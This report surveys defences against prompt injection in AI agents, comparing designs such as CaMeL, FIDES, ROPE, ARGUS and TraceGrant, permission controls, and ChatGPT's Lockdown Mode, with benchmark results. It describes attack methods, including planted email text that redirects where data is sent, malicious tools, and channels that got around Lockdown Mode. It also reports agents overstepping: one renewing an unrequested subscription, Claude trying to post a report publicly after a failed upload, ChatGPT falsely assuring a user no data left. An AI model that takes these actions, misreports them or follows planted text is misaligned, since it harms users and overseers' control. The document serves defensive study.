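Training is worth doing even if it can't stop every attack. It adds no overhead at each step, leaves fewer attacks for other safeguards to catch, and helps with judgements that are hard to write as fixed rules, such as whether a supplier's request fits what the buyer asked for. OpenAI also uses the attacks it discovers to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

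Extra layers of defense help most when they fail in different ways. When Guo and colleagues added a monitor to check their trained model's answers, human attackers succeeded in 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%. That is about 19 successes instead of 31, so chance could explain some of the difference. The monitor was also a second copy of the same model, and text that misleads one may well mislead the other. In their tests with fixed attacks, several safeguards that had helped the original model gave the trained one little extra protection and reduced its abilities, and some made it less resistant to attacks.

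## Can software around the model keep trusted and untrusted content apart?

Some researchers assume that an attacker can fool any model, including one that monitors another, so they use ordinary code to limit what untrusted text can affect. A supplier's email might then influence the wording of a reply but not who receives it. Jing and colleagues find this idea behind several recent designs, which enforce the boundaries through the structure of the system rather than relying on the model to obey a prompt.

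Attackers can't get past this kind of check by rewording their text. In tests, the strictest versions have stopped nearly every attack, but they have also prevented agents from completing many ordinary tasks, especially those where the agent has to read something before it knows what to do.

### Two models, one of which never reads the email

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller passes material between them but never shows the privileged model free text written by the quarantined model.

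Suppose the buyer asks for a summary of the supplier's latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it to the buyer at the privileged model's request. The privileged model uses both names but never receives the text they stand for, so an instruction in the email can't reach the model that controls the tools.

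The one exception is when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list, such as "order", "complaint" or "other". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can also mislead the buyer, for example into pasting private data into a website. The post was a proposal and included no tests.

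Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness in the two-model pattern, which protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to the contact named in an email. The privileged model plans to get the email, have the quarantined model find the address, and send the schedule there. If an attacker wrote the email, planted text can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The assistant then carries out the plan as written and sends the schedule to the attacker.

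### CaMeL: a fixed plan and a record of where values came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, Google DeepMind's system for keeping trusted and untrusted content apart. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has seen only the request when it writes the program, so text in an email can't add a step. A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line and tags each result with its source and who may read it.

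For the buyer's request, the program might look like this:

| Line of the program | Result | Source recorded in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Get the latest email | The email | An outside sender |
| Have the quarantined model find the contact's address | One email address | An outside sender, because the address came from the email |
| Get the delivery schedule | The schedule | The company's files |
| Send the schedule to the address | A sent email, if the policy allows it | |

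Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks it against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the interpreter asks the buyer to approve this address because it came from an outside sender. An address that her policy already lists as trusted would need no approval. The quarantined model also must return its answer in a set format, here a single email address, so it can't pass a paragraph of instructions to the program.

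The split can also improve privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so a small model running on the buyer's computer could do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see her request but none of her emails or files.

Willison welcomed CaMeL mainly because it doesn't rely on more AI to catch attacks. He argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that work. This is a good argument against relying on a detector when an attacker can keep trying. But avoiding AI detection doesn't by itself make CaMeL safe, because its interpreter will enforce a bad policy if it is given one.

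### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, a technique security researchers have studied since the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label, and the software works out a new label whenever it combines data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues applied the technique to agents in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the two-model pattern.

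A label has two parts. The integrity part, *i*, is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part, *R*, is the set of people who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (the less trusted of *i*₁ and *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

A result made from two inputs is untrusted if either input is, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. So only the buyer may read a reply that combines the delivery schedule with the buyer's private price notes.

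Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows an action with real consequences only if trusted data led to it. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. The rules can treat each part of a call differently. For an email, the policy can require that the decision to send and the recipient's address come from trusted data but accept untrusted text in the body, since a reply usually has to draw on the message it answers.

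Here is how such a policy would handle three emails from the buyer's assistant:

| Proposed email | Is the address trusted? | May the recipient read the contents? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule, to an address found in a stranger's email | No | No | Blocked |
| Schedule, to the supplier's address in the buyer's contacts | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| Schedule and price notes, to the same supplier | Yes | No | Blocked |

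The last row matters if an attacker has taken over the supplier's real account. The address is then correct and passes every check. The attacker would get the schedule but not the price notes.

In an ordinary agent with labels, one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks most of what the agent might do next. FIDES avoids this by storing an untrusted value under a name, as in Willison's pattern, but only if the value would lower the label of the whole context, so the model still sees everything else.

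When the agent has to know what an email says before it can continue, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer in a restricted format and include that format in the answer's label. Suppose the buyer wants a calendar entry if any of her latest emails proposes a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads only that answer. A second query extracts the date and names, which go straight to the calendar tool and stay hidden from the planning model. A planted instruction could turn a "no" into a "yes", but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email and reject a sentence from the same email.

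### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with GPT-4o as the model. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With policy checks, none succeeded against either FIDES or an ordinary agent with the same labels and policies. Hiding values therefore didn't add security in this test, but it let the agent complete more tasks when nobody attacked it.

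| Setting | Ordinary agent, no protection | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

With GPT-4o, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 84% to 50%, a loss of utility that Costa and colleagues describe as modest. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden values or called tools it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, made fewer of these mistakes and raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%. Stronger models can evidently recover part of the loss, although they can't complete tasks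 that the policy rules out.

The count of zero successful attacks against FIDES with policies means that no attack broke the policy, though some may still have had an effect. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and excluded attempts that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed (such as Slack messages without links), and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. They also labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company wouldn't have a list of the fields that attackers will use, so its labels would contain mistakes that this test couldn't reveal.

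Hiding information can also make an agent guess. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the description of an untrusted transaction, so the model judged it suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The change broke no policy and AgentDojo counted the task as a success, but the agent had acted without the information it needed.

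### A separate environment for each application

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates the applications themselves instead of using labels to track data within a shared system. If a user asks an assistant without this separation to find the cheaper ride from two ride-hailing apps, one app's description can contain an instruction for the model to inflate the other's fare.

In IsolateGPT, each app runs in its own environment, with its own instance of the language model and the earlier context the app needs. A central hub receives the user's request and sends it to the right app. Apps can work together only by passing requests in a defined format through the hub, with the user's permission. An instruction from one ride-hailing app therefore never reaches the model instance that handles a competing app.

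This also prevents some accidents. A travel app and a symptom checker may both request "personal data", but the term may cover different information in each. A shared model could give the travel app health details the user entered for the symptom checker.

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT protected against the attacks and accidents in their case studies and completed the same tasks as a version without isolation. It took less than 30% longer than that version on about three quarters of requests.

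But isolating apps from each other doesn't keep trusted and untrusted content apart within one app. The buyer's mail app has the whole lethal trifecta by itself, so a planted instruction could do harm without leaving that app's environment. IsolateGPT suits a user who installs tools from many suppliers, while labels are more useful against a hostile document inside a trusted tool, and a system could use both.

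### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The most serious objection to these designs is that a system can't plan a task entirely from the user's request if the request lacks necessary details, and people often don't know those details when they assign the task. "Pay my latest electricity bill" doesn't include the amount or the account, and "do what Alice asked in her email" doesn't even specify the action.

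Wang and colleagues argue that this weakness went unnoticed because the usual benchmarks contain few tasks that depend on context, so a defence that ignores everything the agent reads scores well on security and loses little utility. They tested eight defences on such tasks, and none combined strong security, high utility and speed. Some cost up to three times as much as the undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

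Costa and colleagues classify only about a fifth of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to read something before it can choose its next action. Most of those tasks are in banking and Slack, where policies also reduced utility the most.

Google DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Ma and colleagues then ran it on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it goes. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, even without an attack. No attack succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent couldn't complete the tasks anyway.

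*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also says that CaMeL completes fewer tasks because it doesn't let the agent return to planning after seeing a result. This may not fully explain CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn, because it also failed the 22 of 60 tasks in which the request either named the action and every detail or only asked for information. The way Ma and colleagues adapted CaMeL to the benchmark may have contributed, and they were testing it as a competitor to their own defence.

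Hiding text can create new errors. Another defence in the same tests, PFI, masks untrusted content before the planning model sees it. When a user asked an agent to send access keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox, PFI masked the address, so the model made up an address and sent the keys to it.

### ARGUS: checking the evidence for each action

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent act on what it reads only if legitimate evidence supports the action. It keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and done, with links showing what led to what. It splits each new text into passages and marks them as benign or anomalous. Before the agent changes anything, ARGUS traces the details of the action back to the passages they came from. If any came from an anomalous passage, it checks whether the benign passages alone would support the same action. It also checks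 the action against limits drawn from the user's request.

In an email, a supplier might ask for delivery dates and add that company policy requires a copy of the price notes. The question about dates fits the buyer's request. If nothing the agent has read shows that such a policy exists, ARGUS should mark the passage about the policy as anomalous. The agent can still see that passage but can't use it to justify sending the notes.

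Weng and colleagues built a benchmark for this, AgentLure, with 40 tasks that depend on context and eight kinds of attack on each. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ARGUS cut attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it, a difference of two tasks. ARGUS also raised token use by 24%. Another defence, MELON, cut attack success further, to 1.6%, but the agent completed only 65% of the tasks with it.

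However, stopping an attack didn't usually enable the agent to complete the user's task. Under attack, the agent completed 34.1% of tasks with ARGUS and 38.4% with no defence.

ARGUS also drops the assumption behind CaMeL and FIDES, because it relies on judgements that language models make after reading the attacker's text. In these tests, both the checkers and the agent used GPT-4o-mini. The defence depends heavily on the step that marks passages, and attack success rose to 25% without that step.

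Weng and colleagues gave attackers the full design and a record of why each earlier attempt had failed. Attack success rose only to 5.9%, which is encouraging, but success with planted messages between agents rose from 2.5% to 15%. Each rewritten attack got only one scored attempt, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

### ROPE: rules that change with the request

ROPE, the defence by Ma and colleagues, uses ordinary code instead of a language model for the final check. Its designers first list every tool that can change something and every sensitive detail those tools take, such as the recipient of a payment. Each detail gets a default rule about where its value may come from. When a request arrives, a language model called the router reads only the request and trusted account information, such as the user's contacts, and adjusts the rules to suit the task. The code enforces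 the adjusted rules from then on.

The agent may take a value from the user's request, from a source she named, or from her own protected records, such as past orders. For a recipient address, the check is

allow *v* only if *v* appears in full in a text from a source the rule accepts

Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to send the schedule to the contact named in the supplier's email. The router lists the supplier's verified address as a source, so the code accepts a contact address from any email that the mail server confirms was sent from that address. A stranger can impersonate the supplier in an email, but the server records the real sender, and the code rejects any address found only in that email. CaMeL would have needed the buyer's approval in both cases. ROPE lets the genuine request through without approval, and the agent can still change its plan as it reads.

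Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't pass a rule of this kind, provided the platform's records are accurate and the list of sensitive details is complete. Rewording that text doesn't change whether the code accepts a given value, but the text can still lead the agent to pick the wrong accepted value.

On AgentDyn, ROPE kept attack success at 0.2% to 0.3% with four models. With GPT-4o, it retained 84% of the tasks that the undefended agent completed. The share was 79% for GPT-4o-mini, 69% for Qwen3 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

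ROPE also did well against attacks spread over many steps. Ma and colleagues used about 250 ready-made cases from AgentLAB.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With ROPE | User's tasks completed under attack with ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 | 69.8% | 0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 0% | 45.7% |

No attack succeeded in about 250 cases, but the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 1%, and the attacks were not written to target ROPE. There is still good reason to expect the result to hold for the values that ROPE checks, because spreading an attack over several steps can make it more persuasive but doesn't change where the attacker's account number came from.

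The results depend heavily on the quality of the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model than the agents it protected. With cheaper routers, attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8% because they loosened rules they should have left alone. When routers could only tighten the rules, every attack failed, but the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers, compared with 37% under the original set-up.

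ROPE and ARGUS handle the electricity bill differently. In one AgentDyn task, the account number appears only in the bill, which anyone could have altered, so ROPE blocks the payment. This kind of block accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something. ARGUS can allow the payment if a model finds the bill consistent with everything else the agent has read. It therefore allows more genuine bills to be paid, but it may also allow a convincing forgery. As with the buyer's invoice, someone has to confirm the account number in another way.

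### The results side by side

| Defence | Benchmark and model | Attack success, without → with the defence | Tasks completed with no attack, without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.4% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.4% → 0.3% | 53.3% → 45.0% |
| FIDES with policies | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successes → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| ARGUS | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 38.1% → 5.0% | 65.0% → 69.0% |
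| ARGUS | AgentLure, GPT-4o-mini | 28.8% → 3.8% | 92.5% → 87.5% |
| IsolateGPT | Case studies for attacks, LangChain's benchmarks for tasks | Protected in the case studies | No loss |

Only the CaMeL and ROPE rows can be compared directly, because they come from the same test. ROPE's advantage also depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, where requests are more specific, attacks succeeded against it about 4% of the time, and two competing defences had a similar balance of security and utility.

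GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old models that follow planted instructions far more often than models from late 2026 do. Fewer attacks would succeed against a current agent even without these defences, so adding them would help less. They might also reduce its utility less, as FIDES did with o1.

### False content in permitted places

These systems control where data goes and which actions it can trigger, but they can't ensure that the data is true. In FIDES, an email can still make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary. Every check passes when the agent sends that summary to the right person.

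Ma and colleagues traced all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests with standard attack text. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting. In 21, nearly all of them in Slack, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient. For example, a user asked for a summary of an article for her colleague Alice, and the agent also sent Alice a phishing link from the article. In the other seven, the user had relied entirely on a document for a sensitive detail, and an attacker could alter that document.

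A planted sentence could therefore make the buyer's assistant promise the supplier a discount in her name. Checking the recipient would not prevent this, because the supplier is the correct recipient and is allowed to read the whole email. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also require the body to contain only trusted text, but the assistant could then hardly answer any email. The buyer would do better to read replies that commit the company to something before they are sent.

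### Labels that spread

A label for a whole context has to match the least trusted item in it. If the assistant loads 3,000 emails into a million-token window and one comes from a stranger, everything it writes from that context is untrusted. Likewise, only people who may read all 3,000 emails may read the answer. Long contexts therefore make these labels less useful, even if the model handles the length perfectly.

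Hiding values keeps untrusted content out of the planning model's context, but the quarantined model's output still inherits the labels of everything that model read. Some methods try to find the parts of the context that influenced an answer and apply only the labels of those parts. One method then regenerates the answer from those parts alone. Others rely on a model's judgement of which parts mattered, which an attacker may be able to influence.

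Labels can also disappear too early. According to Stanley and colleagues, CaMeL tracks them only within one program and FIDES only within one task. A note saved from a stranger's email could therefore return in a later task without its label.

### Policies somebody has to write

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison says this makes him "deeply nervous", since he finds such policies hard to get right even after two decades in the field. A cautious policy also requires frequent approvals, which brings back the problem of tired users approving too much.

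ROPE moves most of this work to the people who set up the system. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list of sensitive details and default rules, and the researchers reviewed it. The list is short, but ROPE's guarantee doesn't cover any detail the list omits. ROPE also assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, so it offers no guarantee against a malicious add-on.

GAAP, the system by Stanley and colleagues, builds its policy as the user works. It tracks private items, such as a passport number, and prompts the user for approval before an item goes to a new recipient. It saves the answer, so the user doesn't have to approve the same disclosure twice. GAAP also logs what each outside service has received. If an airline has the user's passport number, GAAP treats a later confirmation from the airline as possibly containing it, and checks before emailing the confirmation to a friend.

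GAAP treats all text as untrusted, so it doesn't need to identify which text is safe. Stanley and colleagues report that it blocked every attempt to disclose private data and reduced task success by at most 10%. But it protects only confidentiality. It wouldn't stop a planted instruction to delete an email thread, because the deletion would disclose nothing.

### What the agent's actions reveal

An agent can leak a secret without sending it. Suppose the buyer tells her assistant to accept any price within the limit in her notes and to decline anything higher. The assistant replies only "accepted" or "declined". If the limit is a whole number of euros between 1 and 1,024, the supplier can still find it with ten well-chosen offers, because each answer halves the remaining range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

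FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove that it can stop secret data from flowing directly into a message that outsiders can read, a property known as explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what someone can infer from which tools the agent calls, in what order, or how quickly. To close that gap, the system would have to forbid almost every action visible to outsiders once the agent had read anything secret. The buyer's assistant could then read her price notes or answer the supplier, but not both in the same task.

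## How much do narrower permissions and blocked outbound channels help?

A company can also limit what an agent can do after an attacker has misled it. Most of the controls are familiar from ordinary computer security. They reliably stop the kinds of theft their designers foresaw but do little against other kinds. The most common control, asking the user to approve each action, has done badly in tests.

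### Permissions that end with the task

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one way to do this for agents. When someone assigns a task, software creates a token that records who assigned it, which agent is doing it and for what purpose. The agent's software then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. The model can't reveal these credentials because they stay out of its context.

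The buyer's assistant might get permission to read the supplier's thread and the contract, and save a draft. A planted instruction to pay an invoice would fail because the task didn't include permission to make payments. If an instruction stayed in memory until the next day, the old credentials would have expired by then.

Making permissions expire helps less against fraud in the documents a task uses. Suppose the assistant pays 50 invoices a year and each payment permission lasts ten minutes. The assistant can then make payments for only about eight hours a year, and a planted email that it reads at any other time can't trigger a payment. But an altered invoice can still cause a fraudulent payment, because the assistant reads the invoice while it has permission to pay.

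A permission can also be too broad for the task even if the agent stays within every technical limit. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a new contract that nobody asked for.

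### Five controls in the mailbox

| Control | What it means for the buyer's assistant | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for one task | It can open only the supplier's thread and the contract | Theft of the price notes | A false promise in the reply |
| Read-only by default | It can't send, delete or pay | Deleted threads and false payments | A misleading summary, or a leak through a web request |
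| Sandbox | Code it runs can't reach the rest of her computer | Damage to her other files | Misuse of the mailbox, which it reaches through a tool |
| List of allowed recipients | It can email only her contacts | Price notes sent to a stranger | Price notes sent to a contact whose account the attacker controls |
| Human approval | She confirms each email | Any harmful email she recognizes | Any harmful email she approves without reading |

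The controls work better together. With the first and fourth, the assistant has no price notes to leak and can't write to strangers. The buyer would still have to check the reply for false promises.

Sandboxes stopped most of the attacks aimed at them in the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, but sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

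A list of allowed destinations can be too coarse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own work in which Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Many companies keep private code on such sites, so the list could easily include them. Anthropic's software now also checks whether the specific destination is public before it allows code to be sent there.

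### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

C covers more than the outbound channel in the trifecta, because changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions.

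Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. With B and C, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. With A and C, it has no access to sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment. With A and B, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. The version with A and B again suits the buyer best.

The weak point is the combination of A and C. According to Meta, an injection that reaches an email assistant of this kind has no meaningful impact. Willison objected in an addition to his post *New prompt injection papers* (November 2025) that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data. An agent with no access to the buyer's data could still follow a planted instruction to submit a false complaint about her supplier through a public form.

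Meta could reply that any system where an agent can do serious harm counts as sensitive, which would give the agent all three properties. The rule would then depend on someone classifying every system correctly. Willison concluded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta limits its claim to the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that the rule doesn't cover spam, false information in answers or an agent's own mistakes.

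The rule applies to a session, and an agent may change its properties partway through. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any planted instruction is still in its context, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds. Starting a new session also works if the new session loads no poisoned memory notes.

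### TraceGrant: authority tied to one request

Unlike the Rule of Two, which restricts a whole session, *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricts each action. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model turns the user's request into a contract, and ordinary code checks that it is valid. The contract lists the actions the agent may take, the steps it must complete, the permitted sources for missing details and the conditions for calling the task finished.

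If the buyer asks the agent to pay an invoice, the contract might allow one payment, with the amount and account number taken from that invoice. When the agent proposes a payment, code checks that this step is due, that both values came from the invoice and that the agent hasn't already paid. If all three checks pass, the code issues a single-use permission. Text in the invoice can supply an account number, but it can't add a second payment or an email.

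These are the main results, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model.

| Benchmark | Attack success, without → with TraceGrant | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attack cases | 9.6% → 0% | 85.3% → 80.7% | 73.1% → 77.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, 400 attack cases | 85.0% → 0% | 84.0% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 83.0% |

Tasks took 32% longer on AgentDojo and 41% longer on Agent Security Bench, and used more tokens on both.

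The drop from 85% to zero is weaker evidence for the whole system than it seems. The attacks in Agent Security Bench add a malicious tool to the agent's set. Liao and colleagues fixed the list of tools before the malicious ones arrived, so no contract could include them. Fixing the list is a sensible precaution against add-ons that change after approval, but it would probably have stopped these attacks on its own.

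AgentDojo doesn't isolate the effect of the checks on individual actions either, because attack success rose only to 0.8% when the researchers switched them off. They tested the checks more directly by submitting 82 forbidden actions, such as repeated payments and payments with details from the wrong source. TraceGrant rejected all of them with the checks on and 11% with the checks off.

Liao and colleagues also used full knowledge of the design to write attacks for 100 high-risk cases. Two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had put his own account number. In the other, a landlord's notice about a rent change also gave a new account. The contract controlled the amount and which payment to change, but left out the recipient because that field was optional.

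The second case shows how easily people miss such a field. Two annotators produced and verified reference contracts for all 97 of AgentDojo's user tasks, and none of TraceGrant's contracts allowed more than theirs, so the reference contract for the rent task probably had the same gap. A company could fix the omission by requiring a source for every optional field, but the altered bill would still pass.

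### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, works mainly by closing outbound channels. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting disables features through which data could leave, using fixed controls that a misled model can't override, rather than looking for planted instructions. The *Lockdown Mode* help page gives the details.

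| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but users can upload them |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections |
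| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to network access |

Stored pages come from OpenAI's own network, so the attacker's server never receives a request with stolen data in its URL. Codex has separate settings that let developers list the domains it may contact.

The buyer would lose most of what her assistant does for her. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, reports that the mode switches off live access to connected apps and changes made through them. On a personal account, she would have to upload the supplier's email and the contract, ask for a draft and send it herself. The assistant would still be useful, but it would be closer to a chatbot than an agent.

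In a managed workspace, an administrator could let the assistant read the buyer's mail and save drafts. OpenAI advises against allowing any change that an attacker might see, which rules out sending email to outsiders. Under the same guidance, saving a draft that only the buyer can see is a medium risk. Reading from a trusted app is also a medium risk, because the data could then be stolen through another route.

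OpenAI acknowledges that a planted instruction in an uploaded file or a stored page can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. It also says data can still leave through apps that remain on, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat, and a misleading answer might persuade someone to do so.

Willison welcomed the setting but, according to Mascellino, pointed out that its existence implies that ordinary ChatGPT can't fully block a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, but acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address the risks of some network features. It labels these features "Elevated Risk" and lets users decide whether to use them, though users have little basis for judging the size of the risk.

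### Two routes the blocks missed

Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through a feature that displays web pages inside ChatGPT. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could use this feature to steal chat data, and that this required no click in the desktop application. The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat. The attacker could also display a convincing fake update to trick the victim into installing malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

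The flaw was in the preview feature's own restrictions. Lockdown Mode was meant to keep data from leaving, but its protection depended on every other part of the application that could open a connection.

Check Point had found a similar problem earlier in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet access there, but the environment still depended on a background network service that could carry small pieces of data out. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT posing as a doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described his symptoms, the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment.

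The approval step didn't help. Before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user what will be sent and where. Here it showed nothing, because neither the model nor the software around it treated the activity as sending data. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently said it hadn't, but such assurances are unreliable when the model can't observe the network.

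Check Point Research reported the flaw to OpenAI, which had already identified the underlying problem. OpenAI completed its fix on 20 February 2026, a week after announcing Lockdown Mode.

### What a closed route is worth

Write *R* for all the routes by which data can leave a system and *B* for the routes its designers have blocked. The system is closed only if

*R* ∖ *B* = ∅

meaning that no route is left over. The designers know *B*, but they can never be sure they have found all of *R*. The preview and the background service were both in *R* without being in *B*, and so was the internal package service that carried data between ChatGPT accounts. A determined attacker needs only one such route.

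The blocks still help despite this serious limit. If an assistant can load images from any address, an attacker only has to write a persuasive email. Once that route is closed, the attacker also has to find a software fault that OpenAI's engineers missed, and the attack stops working against every user when they fix it.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode probably helps most against criminals who send the same text to thousands of people, since they depend on routes that work in most accounts. It helps less for an executive whose documents justify months of research by an attacker, although OpenAI designed it for such people. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published attack success rates with and without the mode, so outsiders can't say how much theft it prevents.

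### How carefully people read approval prompts

Many systems ask the user for permission when a fixed rule would block too much, and users nearly always agree. Anthropic first reported that people accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, then reported 97% in August 2026.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99.9% of prompts. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 paid testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, but never executed it.

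Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the reviewer had allowed, so combining both would have blocked 943.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment and might have read more carefully on a real project. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was making the automated reviewer its default. But the decline over a session fits earlier research, summarized in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), showing that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it.

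Asking users to approve an agent's actions doesn't always prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what would happen. For example, a prompt may show a short command to run a script without revealing that the script deletes a folder. The reports describe only failures, so they can't show how often a prompt prevented one.

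A prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to send an email?" would be nearly useless to the buyer. A good prompt would show the recipient, the full text and any attachment, and warn her if the address was new. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, so that users can save their attention for payments and deletions.

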